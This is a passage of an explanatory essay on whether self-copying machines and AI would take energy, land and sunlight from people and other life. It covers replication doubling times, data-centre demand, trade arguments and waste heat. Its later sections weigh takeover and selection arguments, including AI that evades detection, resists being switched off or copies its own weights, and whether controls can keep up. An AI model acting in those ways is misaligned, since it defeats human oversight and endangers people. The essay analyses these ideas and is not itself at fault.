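| Doubling time | about 3 years | about 5 days |

The machine has 23 times as much power left for growth, but building each copy requires 5,000 times as much energy, so doubling takes more than 200 times as long. If a machine had to be complete before it could do any work, its doubling time would rise to 4.5 years.

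The figures for algae are fairly cautious. One megajoule is the energy in about 50 grams of dried algae. *Microbes*, a review of microbes as food, reports that commercial algae farms rarely exceed 1.5% efficiency, which would yield about 3 watts per square metre in sunny southern Sicily. At that rate, the algae in the example would double in two and a half days.

Better solar cells would not close the gap. Even if the machine turned all 170 watts of sunlight into electricity, it would still take eight months to double. Making it cheaper to copy has a much larger effect:

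| Energy to build a square metre of machine | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 5,000 MJ | 3.1 years |
| 1,000 MJ | 7.5 months |
| 100 MJ | 23 days |
| 23 MJ | 5 days |

The easiest way to reduce the energy needed to build the machine is to make it thinner. Freitas considered hypothetical airborne robots with a radius of one micrometre, about the size of a bacterium. He assumed that they were only 10% efficient and needed 100 megajoules per kilogram to build, and found that they could copy themselves in about 3 to 15 hours. Enough of them to shade a square metre would weigh less than 3 grams and take about 0.27 megajoules to build. A robot with half the radius would copy itself in half the time, because the light it catches depends on its area while the energy to build it depends on its volume. Nobody has built such a robot, and Freitas thought that building one would take a long and deliberate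 effort.

Algae are also unusually fast-growing competitors. Freitas gives figures for land vegetation, most of it trees, that imply it stores about 100 megajoules per square metre and adds about 19 a year. At that rate, the vegetation would take more than five years to add as much energy as it already holds, even if nothing ate it and none of it decayed. The machine in the example takes 4.5 years to collect enough energy to replace itself.

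### When the ground is full

Starting from one square metre, the algae could cover a square kilometre in three and a half months, while the machines would need 63 years. Once either has covered the ground, growing faster no longer brings it more light, and new growth can only replace what it loses.

A panel on legs above the algae blocks their light. The algae could recolonise a cleared patch within days, but they can't grow up past the panel. They can grow on its surface, so the machine would have to keep it clean. The machine can therefore displace the algae despite growing more slowly, as trees displace grass, if it survives long enough to build its first panels and those panels supply enough energy to build more.

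Machines also stop multiplying once they cover all the ground. Freitas calls this the "opacity brake". He calculates that a single airborne robot with a radius of about a quarter of a micrometre could multiply until its copies blocked all the sunlight on Earth in two days. After that, a new robot could run only by shading another, so output would stay constant. The robots would have used only a tiny fraction of the carbon in the atmosphere by then, and would need another 72 days to use up the rest.

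In the example, a full field of machines still has 35 watts per square metre left after upkeep. The machines could use this power to clear neighbouring land or keep competitors out. The contest would then depend on interference and control of the ground rather than on doubling times.

### What real solar panels pay back

We can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. The energy payback time of a solar panel is how long it takes to generate the amount of energy used to make it. If we ignore upkeep, the growth rate in the formula is one divided by the payback time.

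Philipps and Warmuth put the energy payback time of solar panels at about a year and their lifespan at about 20 years. Frischknecht (2022), in *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems*, gives 1.2 years for a silicon system on a European roof, including the cables, mounting and inverter. Payback time depends heavily on sunshine. For the same type of panel, pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports 0.44 years in India and 1.42 in Canada. With a payback time of one year, the number of panels could double in about eight months if all their output went into making more panels.

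This is much faster than the three years in the example, partly because of how researchers count energy. Carbon Commentary's *Solar panels now pay back the energy used to make them* (2016) reports an estimate of 15.8 megajoules per watt of capacity for a complete system made in 2017. For a panel rated at 200 watts per square metre, that is about 3,200 megajoules per square metre. At 35 watts, generating that much energy would take almost three years, but the published payback time is 1.2 years. Payback studies count each unit of solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy that a power station would have used to produce it. That is reasonable when factories run on electricity, because the studies count the factories' electricity in the same way. But a self-powered system would also have to replace the coal and gas that now heat furnaces directly, so its payback time would be longer.

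The energy needed to make solar panels has fallen quickly. Carbon Commentary gives 36.9 megajoules per watt for about 2006 and 25.9 for about 2011, with energy payback times of 2.8 and 2.0 years. At a 2.8-year payback time, an industry powered entirely by its own panels could double no faster than about every 1.9 years.

The solar industry reached this limit. The researcher Michael Dale told Industrial Info that it was doubling every two years or less, so it was installing new panels before the old ones had generated as much energy as it took to make them. The industry used more energy than its panels produced. pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013) reports that Dale and Sally Benson thought its panels had probably begun to produce more than it used in 2012. The industry could run an energy deficit for years because other power stations supplied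 the difference. A machine system could also grow faster than the formula allows while it had fossil fuels or outside electricity, but not once it had to supply all its own energy.

Demand, grid connections and money now limit the growth of solar power more than the energy needed to make panels does. Philipps and Warmuth put the growth of the solar market at about 27% a year, a doubling every 2.9 years. If a panel generates the energy used to make it in one year, growth at this rate takes only about a quarter of the panels' output.

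### Copying the factory as well as the panel

Payback times measure how quickly panels can generate as much energy as existing factories use to make them. A self-sufficient machine system would also have to copy the factories.

*Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) lists the inputs for one square metre of a common type of solar cell, including slightly more than a square metre of silicon wafer, about 3 grams of metal paste, 240 grams of hydrogen fluoride, three-quarters of a kilogram of liquid nitrogen and 120 litres of water. Turning the wafer into a cell takes 17–20 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and making the wafer, glass and frame takes additional electricity. The full inventory, in *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems* (Götz, Deuber and colleagues, 2026), draws on assessments of 83 factories across the supply chain, from purified silicon to finished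 panels. These factories may be cleaner than average, since the data come from French tenders that reward low carbon emissions.

Stucki also includes three to six billionths of a cell factory per square metre of cells, which spreads each factory over 160 to 350 million square metres. This makes sense for someone buying a panel, but it understates what a fast-growing machine system would have to build, for two reasons.

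The first is growth itself. If factories last 20 years, an industry of constant size replaces 5% of them each year. An industry that doubles every year has to build new factories at a continuous rate of 69% of its existing stock a year, so each panel has to supply the energy to build about 14 times as much factory capacity.

The other is minimum size. A few grams of wheat plant contain everything needed to make more wheat, but a machine system can't include just a tiny fraction of a factory. It needs at least one of each kind of factory it depends on, along with mines, transport, and robots to do the work that people do now. Life cycle inventories normally leave out the energy that supports human workers, but a machine system would have to power their replacements. If all this took four times as much energy as making the panels, a one-year payback time would become five years, and the doubling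 time would rise from eight months to three and a half years.

Engineers who want to build self-copying machines try to shrink this list. Alex Ellery's lunar design uses vacuum tubes instead of chips so that it doesn't need a chip factory. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) concentrates on electric motors, which Ellery considers the key to a machine that can build any other machine, including itself. Drills, mills, 3D printers and robot arms all need motors, so a printer that could make motors from local materials could be much closer to making these machines too. Ellery describes progress in printing motors, which is a step towards self-replication but doesn't demonstrate it.

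A system that makes nearly all of its own parts can still depend on outside suppliers. Suppose a 100-tonne lunar factory can make all of its own parts except one tonne of electronics. Ten doublings would produce 1,024 factories and require about 1,000 tonnes of electronics from Earth. The supply of electronics would limit how fast the factories could multiply, however much sunlight they captured.

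### How quickly could automated industry double?

Some forecasters expect an "industrial explosion" once robots can do all physical work, with robot factories building more robot factories. They estimate that, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI to direct it, the stock of robots and other industrial equipment could at first double in about a year. The number of robots in the world most recently took about six years to double.

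Some forecasters estimate how fast machines could grow by comparing the value factories add each year with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. The forecasters assume that AI could make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

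However, a yoghurt factory can't start producing lathes, and manufacturers depend on mines, railways and power stations that the $5.4 trillion leaves out.

Another estimate is based on how long a robot would take to earn its own price. If a robot cost $40,000 and did work worth $100,000 a year, it would pay for itself in about five months. But a worker's output depends on tools and materials as well as labour, so doubling the number of robots in a workshop without adding machine tools would not double its output. The forecasters allow for such limits, and for cheaper labour in building the robots, and again arrive at roughly a year.

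Energy does not rule this out, since solar panels alone could double in eight months, but it leaves little room for the rest of the system. The forecasters also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, perhaps until doubling takes weeks or days. They point out that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. But these animals eat food that plants have already made from sunlight, often over a large area. A machine with 35 watts per square metre left for growth could double in six weeks only if copying each square metre took about 180 megajoules, including its share of every mine and factory. In 2017, making a solar power system alone took about 17 times as much energy per square metre.

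Doubling at any of these speeds could not last long on Earth. People now use about 20 terawatts, and covering the whole planet with 25%-efficient solar panels would produce about 30,000. If industry's power use doubled each time its size did, it would pass that limit within eleven doublings.

### Brains and chips

A machine system needs computers to run its factories, and the power they use counts as upkeep. In the example, a processor that draws 1,500 watts, including cooling, would use all the power that 43 square metres of machine had left for growth. How much computing the system needs depends on how much energy a chip uses for a given task.

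Comparing brains and chips by power alone is misleading because they can take different amounts of time to do the same work. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, so an hour of thought takes 43 kilojoules, enough to run the 1,500-watt processor for 29 seconds. If the processor finishes the same work sooner than that, it uses less energy than the brain. The limit rises to four minutes if we count the body that the brain needs, which uses about 100 watts. It rises to 96 minutes if we count all the energy humanity uses per person, about 2,400 watts, though a fair comparison would then include the energy needed to make the processor. These limits also change when an AI system uses several processors at once or shares one among several tasks, as many do.

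How the energy use of machines compares with that of brains varies enormously with the task. Stiefel and Coggan (2023) report in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that the supercomputer Frontier performed about 80 billion arithmetic operations per joule. Someone who takes three minutes to multiply two long numbers by hand uses about 2,000 joules of brain energy, more than 100 trillion times as much as Frontier needs for one multiplication.

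Stiefel and Coggan chose a task that favours the brain. They started from a detailed simulation of 10 million mouse neurons, which drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of activity. Scaling this up to a human brain, and correcting for the slow speed, they concluded that brains are 27 trillion times as efficient as computers. (The figures they give for the simulation imply about a quarter of that.) They then estimated the power that an artificial superintelligence would need:

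power = power of one brain × relative efficiency × number of brains to match × margin of superiority

A machine would need 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts to exceed one person by a factor of three, and 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts to exceed all eight billion people by the same factor. The first figure is about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States, and the second is about 2% of the Sun's output. Stiefel and Coggan concluded that superintelligence was highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with existing types of computer.

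The argument depends on intelligence requiring about as much computation as a detailed simulation of neurons. It may not, just as an aeroplane can fly without simulating feathers. Stiefel and Coggan considered this kind of objection and allowed that a simpler imitation of the brain might use a thousandth as much energy, but they thought this would not solve the problem. For a system that had to exceed only one person, however, it would reduce the requirement to 0.97 terawatts, less than the 1.2 terawatts of American generating capacity that they cite.

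Since 2023, chips have become more energy-efficient, and developers have found ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. AI systems now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to the equation, exceeding a single person would require almost 50 times as much power as all of humanity uses, and data centres use only a small part of humanity's total.

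## Would AI systems take the energy that people and other life need?

Data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI systems, used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or 0.055 terawatts, and some of it powered websites, video and storage rather than AI.

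| | Average power (terawatts) |
|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 | 0.055 |
| Human bodies | 0.8 |
| All electricity use in 2025 | 3.3 |
| All human energy use | 20 |
| New growth of plants and algae | about 130 |
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | 120,000 |

The figure for human bodies assumes 100 watts for each of 8.2 billion people. The electricity figure is based on the 28,600 TWh given in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*. Christopher Field and colleagues estimated in 1998 that plants and algae add about 105 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and each gram of carbon in living tissue holds about 40 kilojoules.

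Data centres therefore use about a fifteenth as much power as human bodies. Because they run on electricity rather than food, they compete with people indirectly, through land, water, fuel and money. Solar panels that deliver 43 watts per square metre could supply all 55 gigawatts from about 1,300 square kilometres, less than 0.01% of the world's 16 million square kilometres of cropland. Gaps between the rows of panels would multiply that area a few times.

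In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres could use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). This figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) explains that the scenario includes firmly developed policies not yet in force, but doesn't assume that governments will keep all their pledges. If data centres kept doubling their energy use every five years, they would use as much power as all human bodies combined in about 2045.

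AI also changes energy use outside data centres. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. Even 1% of the 20 terawatts the world uses today is 0.2 terawatts, more than data centres would use in 2030. The IEA also thinks that known uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or about 0.4 terawatts, if companies adopted them widely.

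### Do data centres leave other customers paying more?

Electricity prices are an early test of whether AI's demand leaves less energy for everyone else. From 2015 to 2024, that demand seems to have made electricity slightly cheaper in the United States. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimated that each 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered average household prices by about 0.4%. Prices can fall because many of an electricity company's costs are fixed, and higher sales spread them over more kilowatt-hours. If a company spends $100 million a year on its network and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, the network costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre raises sales by a quarter and the network has room for it, that falls to 8 cents.

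Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies may build data centres where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues instead predicted data-centre growth from the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. They argue that, after allowing for population and economic output, the plan affected electricity prices only through data centres. That is debatable, because highways also attract factories. The plan also predicts data-centre growth only weakly, although the team used a statistical test designed for weak predictors. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies.

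More recent prices suggest the opposite in PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. PJM holds auctions that pay power stations to be available in a future year. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26, and has stayed above $300 since. Demand from data centres was growing faster than companies could add power stations.

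PJM's independent market monitor attributes 9% of the wholesale price in the first seven months of 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, to existing and forecast data centres (Utility Dive, 2026). A household that uses 800 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $8 a month more if its supplier passed on the full cost. Over four auctions, data centres added $29.4 billion, or 46% of what customers paid for capacity (Utility Dive, 2026).

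These findings are compatible. A new customer helps pay for a network that has spare capacity, but competes with other customers for power when supply can't grow quickly enough. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) estimates a delay of about three years between a county's first data centre and grid construction. Watten and colleagues warn that shortages could reverse their result. That may already be happening. Storrow (2026) reports in *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* that average US retail electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025.

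Technology companies bought this power to serve people and other firms. No AI system bid for any of it on its own behalf. Governments can change the terms of these purchases. Many American cities and towns have paused or resisted data-centre projects, and seven technology companies signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to protect other customers from higher bills. The IEA notes that policymakers decide how to divide the cost of new lines and power stations.

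### Moravec's bidding war

In his book *Robot* (1999), Hans Moravec imagined fully automated companies that bid against each other for matter, energy and space. Each has to keep buying or fall behind, so prices rise until people can't afford what they need to live. This could happen even if the machines never attacked people or took any notice of them.

The world has nearly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, which supplies most of the 100 watts that a body needs. Solar panels on the same land could deliver more than 80 kilowatts. A machine company that could profitably use unlimited electricity could therefore far outbid a farmer for the land.

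Rising land prices hurt people who have to rent or buy but make owners richer. Someone who leased out 2,000 square metres in return for 1% of the electricity produced there would receive over 800 watts. A factory that could turn an eighth of that into edible microbes would feed one person. Moravec himself expected people to have some protection, because real markets are not completely free. He thought governments could tax robot industries and use the money to support people comfortably, perhaps for a long time.

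He backed his prediction with an example from natural history. South America was once an island continent with its own marsupials. When land joined it to North America, he wrote, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, because their metabolism, reproduction and nervous systems were slightly better. (Placental mammals, such as dogs and people, develop for longer in the womb than marsupials such as opossums.)

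The fossils don't fit this timetable. Relatives of raccoons reached South America from the north more than 7 million years ago, the land bridge was complete by about 3 million years ago, and animals kept crossing long after that. Many of the southern mammals that died out were placentals too. One of them, the rhinoceros-sized *Toxodon*, survived until about 12,000 years ago, by which time people had arrived.

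Juan Carrillo and colleagues (2020) analysed about 20,000 fossil records to find out why mammals of northern origin became so common in South America. The cause was higher extinction among the native South American mammals. Northern mammals had not crossed at a higher rate than southern ones, and they had not formed new groups faster after they arrived.

Moravec was therefore right that the natives fared worse, but we can't infer from the extinction rates that a better metabolism was the reason. Søren Faurby and Jens-Christian Svenning (2016) proposed that southern mammals were more vulnerable to predators, which is different from losing a competition for food. Francisco Prevosti and colleagues (2013) found that South America's large marsupial-like predators had disappeared before northern predators of similar size arrived, so competition with those newcomers can't explain their loss.

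Some of the animals that survived use very little energy. Marsupials typically use about 30% less at rest than placental mammals of the same size, yet more than 100 species of opossum still live in the Americas. Sloths use even less for their size. Unlike people, these animals couldn't own land or vote for taxes, so their history is a poor guide to what happens in a market with laws.

### Why gains from trade don't guarantee a living

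Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates it with two imaginary countries. He is an AI researcher who expects superintelligent machines to kill everyone unless people stop developing them.

| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
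|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both get what they want in 25 hours for Freedonia and 45 for Sylvania.

The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive. Suppose a machine can do a person's daily work with 0.1 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and the machine costs almost nothing. No employer would pay the person more than the price of that electricity. But a body that runs on 100 watts needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food a day. If food cost the same as electricity per kilowatt-hour, a day's wage would buy at most enough food for one hour. The person would gain by taking the job but would starve without another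 income.

The number of horses and mules in America fell from about 26 million around 1915 to only about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a plough as well as ever, but a tractor did the same work for less than the horse cost to keep. Unlike horses, people can own land or shares, or have a claim on taxes. Those who do could live on that income even if their labour was worth almost nothing, so whether they survive depends on what they own and whether they can keep it.

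### Would machines leave Earth its sunlight?

Yudkowsky was answering a claim common among effective accelerationists, that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He asks what it would cost machines to leave a hole in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight could still reach the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with its own radius r, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius d is the distance from the Sun to the Earth:

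Earth's share = πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²

With r at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, the share is about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or less than half a billionth. The same share of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky gives as the wealth of the businessman Bernard Arnault is $77. Arnault might not give $77 to any particular person who asks, even though he could easily afford it. He also wouldn't buy a biscuit for $77, because he can get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, to get its sunlight through trade, the Earth would have to produce more of what machines value than they could produce from the same sunlight themselves.

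This argument defeats the claim that abundance alone would protect people. It applies only to machines that don't care about people, as Yudkowsky himself says. He adds that 800 gigawatts would power every human body, so machines that did care could keep people alive even without the energy of a whole solar system. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, agreed that superintelligences that didn't care about people would not spare the light. The disagreement is mainly about how much they would care.

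Machines would leave a gap for Earth's sunlight if they valued a living Earth at more than half a billionth of everything else they could do with the Sun's output, so very little concern for life might be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that AI systems might well keep some slight concern for weaker beings, as many people do. Governments have designated about 17% of the world's land as protected areas, a far larger share than the half-billionth in Yudkowsky's argument, although people also benefit from those areas. Christiano didn't think slight concern made a takeover safe. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%.

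The share of energy that machines would give up by sparing the Earth also depends on when they do it. That share is tiny only once they can collect sunlight throughout the solar system. A machine system still confined to the Earth's surface would have to give up much of the sunlight it could reach.

Property law is another possible protection. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that machines would need law to keep the peace among themselves, and that taking people's property could undermine the rules the machines relied on. This protection would be strongest if machines and people had the same legal rights and machines often needed to trust each other's promises. But a powerful group can respect property among its own members while taking it from outsiders. European settlers in North America enforced land titles among themselves on land they had taken from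 Native Americans.

### Heat that harms without competition

The heat that machines give off could also make the Earth too hot for people, even if the machines used nothing that people need. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) warn that continued growth in computing would reach the limit of how much heat the planet can lose, and they say the Earth is already close to that limit. But the limit isn't fixed, because a warmer planet radiates more heat into space. The danger to people depends on how much the Earth would have to warm to radiate the extra heat.

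Suppose machines released 1,200 terawatts from nuclear power, about 60 times humanity's present energy use. The Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, so

added heat = 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> W / 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> m² ≈ 2.4 W per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts of heating per square metre and would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C, on climate scientists' central estimate. If the climate responded to waste heat in the same way, 2.4 watts per square metre would add about 1.8 °C. All human energy use now comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, and data centres' electricity use to about 0.0001.

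Reaching 1,200 terawatts would take about six doublings of humanity's energy use. At one doubling every 30 years, that would take about 180 years. If energy use doubled every year, as some forecasters expect automated industry to do, it would take about six years.

Machines could cause this harm without competing with living things for energy. They could run on uranium that no organism uses, in places where nobody lives, and their heat would still spread through the air and oceans. They also might have no reason of their own to stop at 1,200 terawatts, because chips that work at 70 °C can tolerate a few degrees of warming with better cooling. The same warming would damage crops and make some places dangerously hot for people.

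Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that would have become heat anyway, as Zhu and Zhu point out. Sunlight collected in space and beamed to the ground would add heat, because much of it would otherwise have missed the Earth. Solar panels on bright desert sand can also add some heat. If sand reflects 35% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs an extra 25% of the sunlight, roughly as much energy as it delivers in electricity.

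The carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is a much bigger problem than the heat from burning them. Xiaochun Zhang and Ken Caldeira (2015) calculated that within about 34 days, the carbon dioxide from burning coal traps more heat than the fire released, and that it traps over 100,000 times as much during its time in the atmosphere. This matters for data centres because by 2030, natural gas is likely to supply around 60% of their electricity in the United States and coal nearly half in China, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

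Switching to solar power would avoid most of the heat but need a lot of land. Nuclear stations turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so the stations that released 1,200 terawatts of heat would supply about 400 terawatts of electricity. To match that at 43 watts per square metre, solar panels would have to cover about 9 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the Sahara.

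## Would selection make machines expand whatever their goals?

A system that can take more energy doesn't always take it. The wiring of a typical American house can carry 48 kilowatts, but the household uses a little over one on average, because the people in it buy only as much as they want. A machine system with access to enormous power would threaten life only if something kept it taking more. Its goals, its owners' demands, or competition through prices might do that. Landry and Ellen argue that selection would do it regardless of what anyone wanted, because the machine parts that happen to spread fastest will become the most common.

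As with Hardin's two bank depositors, the faster grower eventually takes over. Suppose that one machine factory in a thousand uses more of its output to copy itself, so that factories of this kind increase by 20% a year and the rest by 10%. If the copies inherit this trait, half of all factories will have it after about 79 years, even if none of them has expansion as a goal.

### Do AI models, firms and factories meet the conditions?

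The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, new individuals resemble those that produced them, and some variants spread faster than others. All three are necessary. For example, if factories did not inherit the copying habit, and each new one had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of having it, the habit would stay rare.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI will easily meet the conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different systems, reuse code and designs from earlier ones, and copy some far more than others. He adds that inheritance requires only resemblance, not reproduction. Microsoft, for example, replaced its browser Internet Explorer with one based on the same technology as Google's Chrome. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking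 Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that AI can meet the conditions, but only at the level of whole trained models and their descendants. It treats a single training run as more like the development of one organism than like evolution.

Others doubt that AI systems have the kind of variation that selection requires. According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), modern AI systems don't naturally have heritable variation, and even a population of models tends to become more alike when they all train towards the same aim.

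Hintze (2026) tested this question directly in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. An AI agent with access to the right files can copy its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. But the copy is exact, so a population of copies has no variation and can't evolve. Hintze therefore used tiny models that copy themselves with errors. Each writes a short program that, when run, trains a new model to write the same program. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and the errors in the rest were all fatal. Hintze then added comments, which the computer ignores, to the program, and one harmless error in a comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring.

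Selection improved these models, but it also favoured accurate copying, because most copying errors that have any effect are harmful. Some populations cut their error rate to zero, which no organism can do, and stopped evolving. Hintze concludes that large models are not developing this way today, since reproducing one by training is expensive and loses much of what the parent learned.

Landry's theory expects variation from sources other than copying, so exact copying doesn't fully answer it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* lists code that machines learn as they work, changes in how they assemble hardware, and new connections between existing parts. A thousand identical models that kept learning in a thousand factories would soon differ, and selection could act on those differences if later copies inherited them. Hintze describes an untested way this could happen, in which a model copies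 its weights and then trains the copy further on inherited text with variations.

Firms meet Lewontin's conditions only loosely. They vary, and profitable ones grow, but they rarely produce new firms, and rivals can copy their methods. Factories can have clearer lines of descent. Under its "Copy Exactly!" policy, Intel reproduces the equipment and procedures of one chip factory in the next, because small differences can spoil the chips. But the policy suppresses variation, and managers choose which factory to copy. Selection could override everyone's goals only in machine systems that copied themselves and passed on their differences, and no existing factory does that.

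### Selection in the wild and selection by breeders

Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI, meaning AI whose behaviour spreads it at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. He expects competition to push companies and armed forces to hand more decisions to AI. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so he expects it to do better. AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to last longer. Because developers can change software quickly, a human lifetime could contain millions of AI generations.

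A rule-breaking agent's success depends on the penalties. If an illegal shortcut earns $10,000 but carries a 1% chance of a $2 million fine, it loses $10,000 on average. Hendrycks accepts that people can change which agents succeed, and he recommends regulation and limits on what agents can do. He also writes that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

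In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object that he uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions also cover breeding, in which people choose which animals reproduce, but the expectation of selfishness comes from selection in the wild, where nobody chooses. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones breed. They have also produced fighting dogs, so the outcome depends on what breeders want. Boudry and Friederich think AI is still a domesticated species in this sense, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw.

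They add that competition can reward safety. Flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, under pressure from regulators and, in aviation, from customers. They concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI could become a grave danger if it "went feral", copying itself without supervision and competing for computing time and money. But they think sufficiently intelligent machines might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

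The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction in a 2026 paper summarised by The Living Library. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. They recommend central human control over AI reproduction, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete".

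Breeders get the traits they select for, which may not be the ones they want. Bulldog breeders chose large heads and narrow hips, and most bulldogs now need a caesarean to give birth. Similarly, developers who reward answers people approve of can end up with an AI that flatters its users.

Obedience would not necessarily protect the rest of life either. Docile cattle replaced the bison because people wanted them to, and obedient machines could take land and energy from other species in the same way. But their expansion would depend on their owners' goals, and could stop if the owners changed their minds or the law required it.

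### Does the control needed always exceed the control available?

Landry intends his theory to apply even to a superintelligent system that starts out with the goal of protecting people, so the theory depends on the premise that no system has enough control to preserve its original goals. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that this premise is plausible but leaves the proof for elsewhere.

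*The Control Problem* explains the reasoning by dividing control into five steps. A system must detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare that with its goals, and act to correct any difference. Each step misses something, partly because sensors are noisy and computing takes time. If each step dealt with 90% of the harmful effects that reached it, all five together would deal with only 59%. Selection, however, can act on any physical effect that helps a part survive or multiply, including effects the system never detects. Ellen therefore concludes that control can't keep up with selection.

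A system can miss most of what happens and still keep control. In the factory example, the expanding kind multiplies by 1.2 each year and the others by 1.1. If inspectors find and close just 10% of the expanding factories each year, those factories multiply by only 1.08, so their share falls. A dog breeder likewise knows very little about what goes on inside a dog but controls which dogs mate. The premise therefore needs to compare how fast harmful variants spread with how fast the system removes them. Ellen compares the range of effects that selection and control can act on, which doesn't tell us which rate is higher.

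He argues more convincingly that inspectors will remove only the variants they can detect, leaving the others to spread. Barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, evolved to look like young rice because farmers pulled up the plants that looked different. Suppose that one factory in 100 million expands in a way that inspection never catches. If it keeps the same growth advantage, factories of its kind will make up half of the total in about 210 years.

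The inspectors would therefore have to keep improving their methods. Expansion would be hard to hide from them because it takes land, materials and power, but a slow poison that some parts released as they multiplied would be harder to notice.

Petillo illustrates the premise with cancer. The body's defences kill most cells that start to grow out of control, but some survive and can kill the body. He leaves open whether a superintelligent system would do better or worse than an immune system. Judging by large animals, defences can keep up as a system grows. Elephants have many times as many cells as people but get far less cancer than that number would predict, and they have about 20 copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while people have one. However, these defences evolved over many generations in which some animals died of cancer, and a machine system that controlled the whole planet might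 not get another chance after a failure.

His other comparison is with the motion of three bodies in space. Tiny errors in measuring their positions grow until long-range forecasts become useless. But engineers can control some systems that they can't forecast far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope follows an unstable path governed by the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, and small thruster firings every few weeks keep it there. This works because engineers know where the telescope should be and can measure its drift. Landry worries that people or machines might not know which quantities to measure.

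Petillo also put the premise into a formula in the discussion of his post:

benefit of AI = x<sup>a</sup> − x<sup>b</sup>

Here x is the AI's capability, a is how fast its power of control grows with capability, and b is how fast the amount it has to control grows. If b is larger than a, the benefit is positive only when x is below 1, which Petillo takes to be too weak to do anything important. But this threshold comes from giving both terms equal weight. If the first term were ten times as large, with a = 1 and b = 1.1, the benefit would stay positive until x reached ten billion. Even if the need for control grows faster, we can't say when control fails without knowing both the growth rates and the starting point.

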